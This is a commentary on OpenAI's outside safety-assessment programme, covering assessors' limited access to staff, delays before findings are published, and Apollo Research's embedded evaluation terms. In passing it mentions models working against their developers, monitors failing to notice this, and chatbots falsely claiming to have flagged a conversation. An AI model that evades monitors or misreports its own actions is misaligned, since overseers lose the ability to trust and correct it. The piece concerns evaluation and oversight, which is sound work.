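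Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme but say clearly that it falls short of the promise. That seems fair, given how little outsiders could see before.

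The timing of publication is another constraint. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers. It makes less sense when a chatbot misdescribes its own abilities, because users go on believing it until somebody tells them it is wrong.

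The announced assessments mostly concern whether models work against their developers and whether monitors would notice. None would show whether a particular user's conversation had gone to a reviewer. But evaluators with this kind of access could take a few hundred conversations in which a chatbot claimed to have flagged the chat and count how many appear in the review queue, which no outside researcher can do. With a matching sample of chats in which it made no such claim, they could estimate how strongly the claim indicates that a chat was flagged.

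OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research already applies this sort of caution to human statements. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, the team can't publish anything based on what an employee tells it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule gives OpenAI some control over bad news, but it also means an employee's remark doesn't count as a finding until a record or an accountable person supports it.
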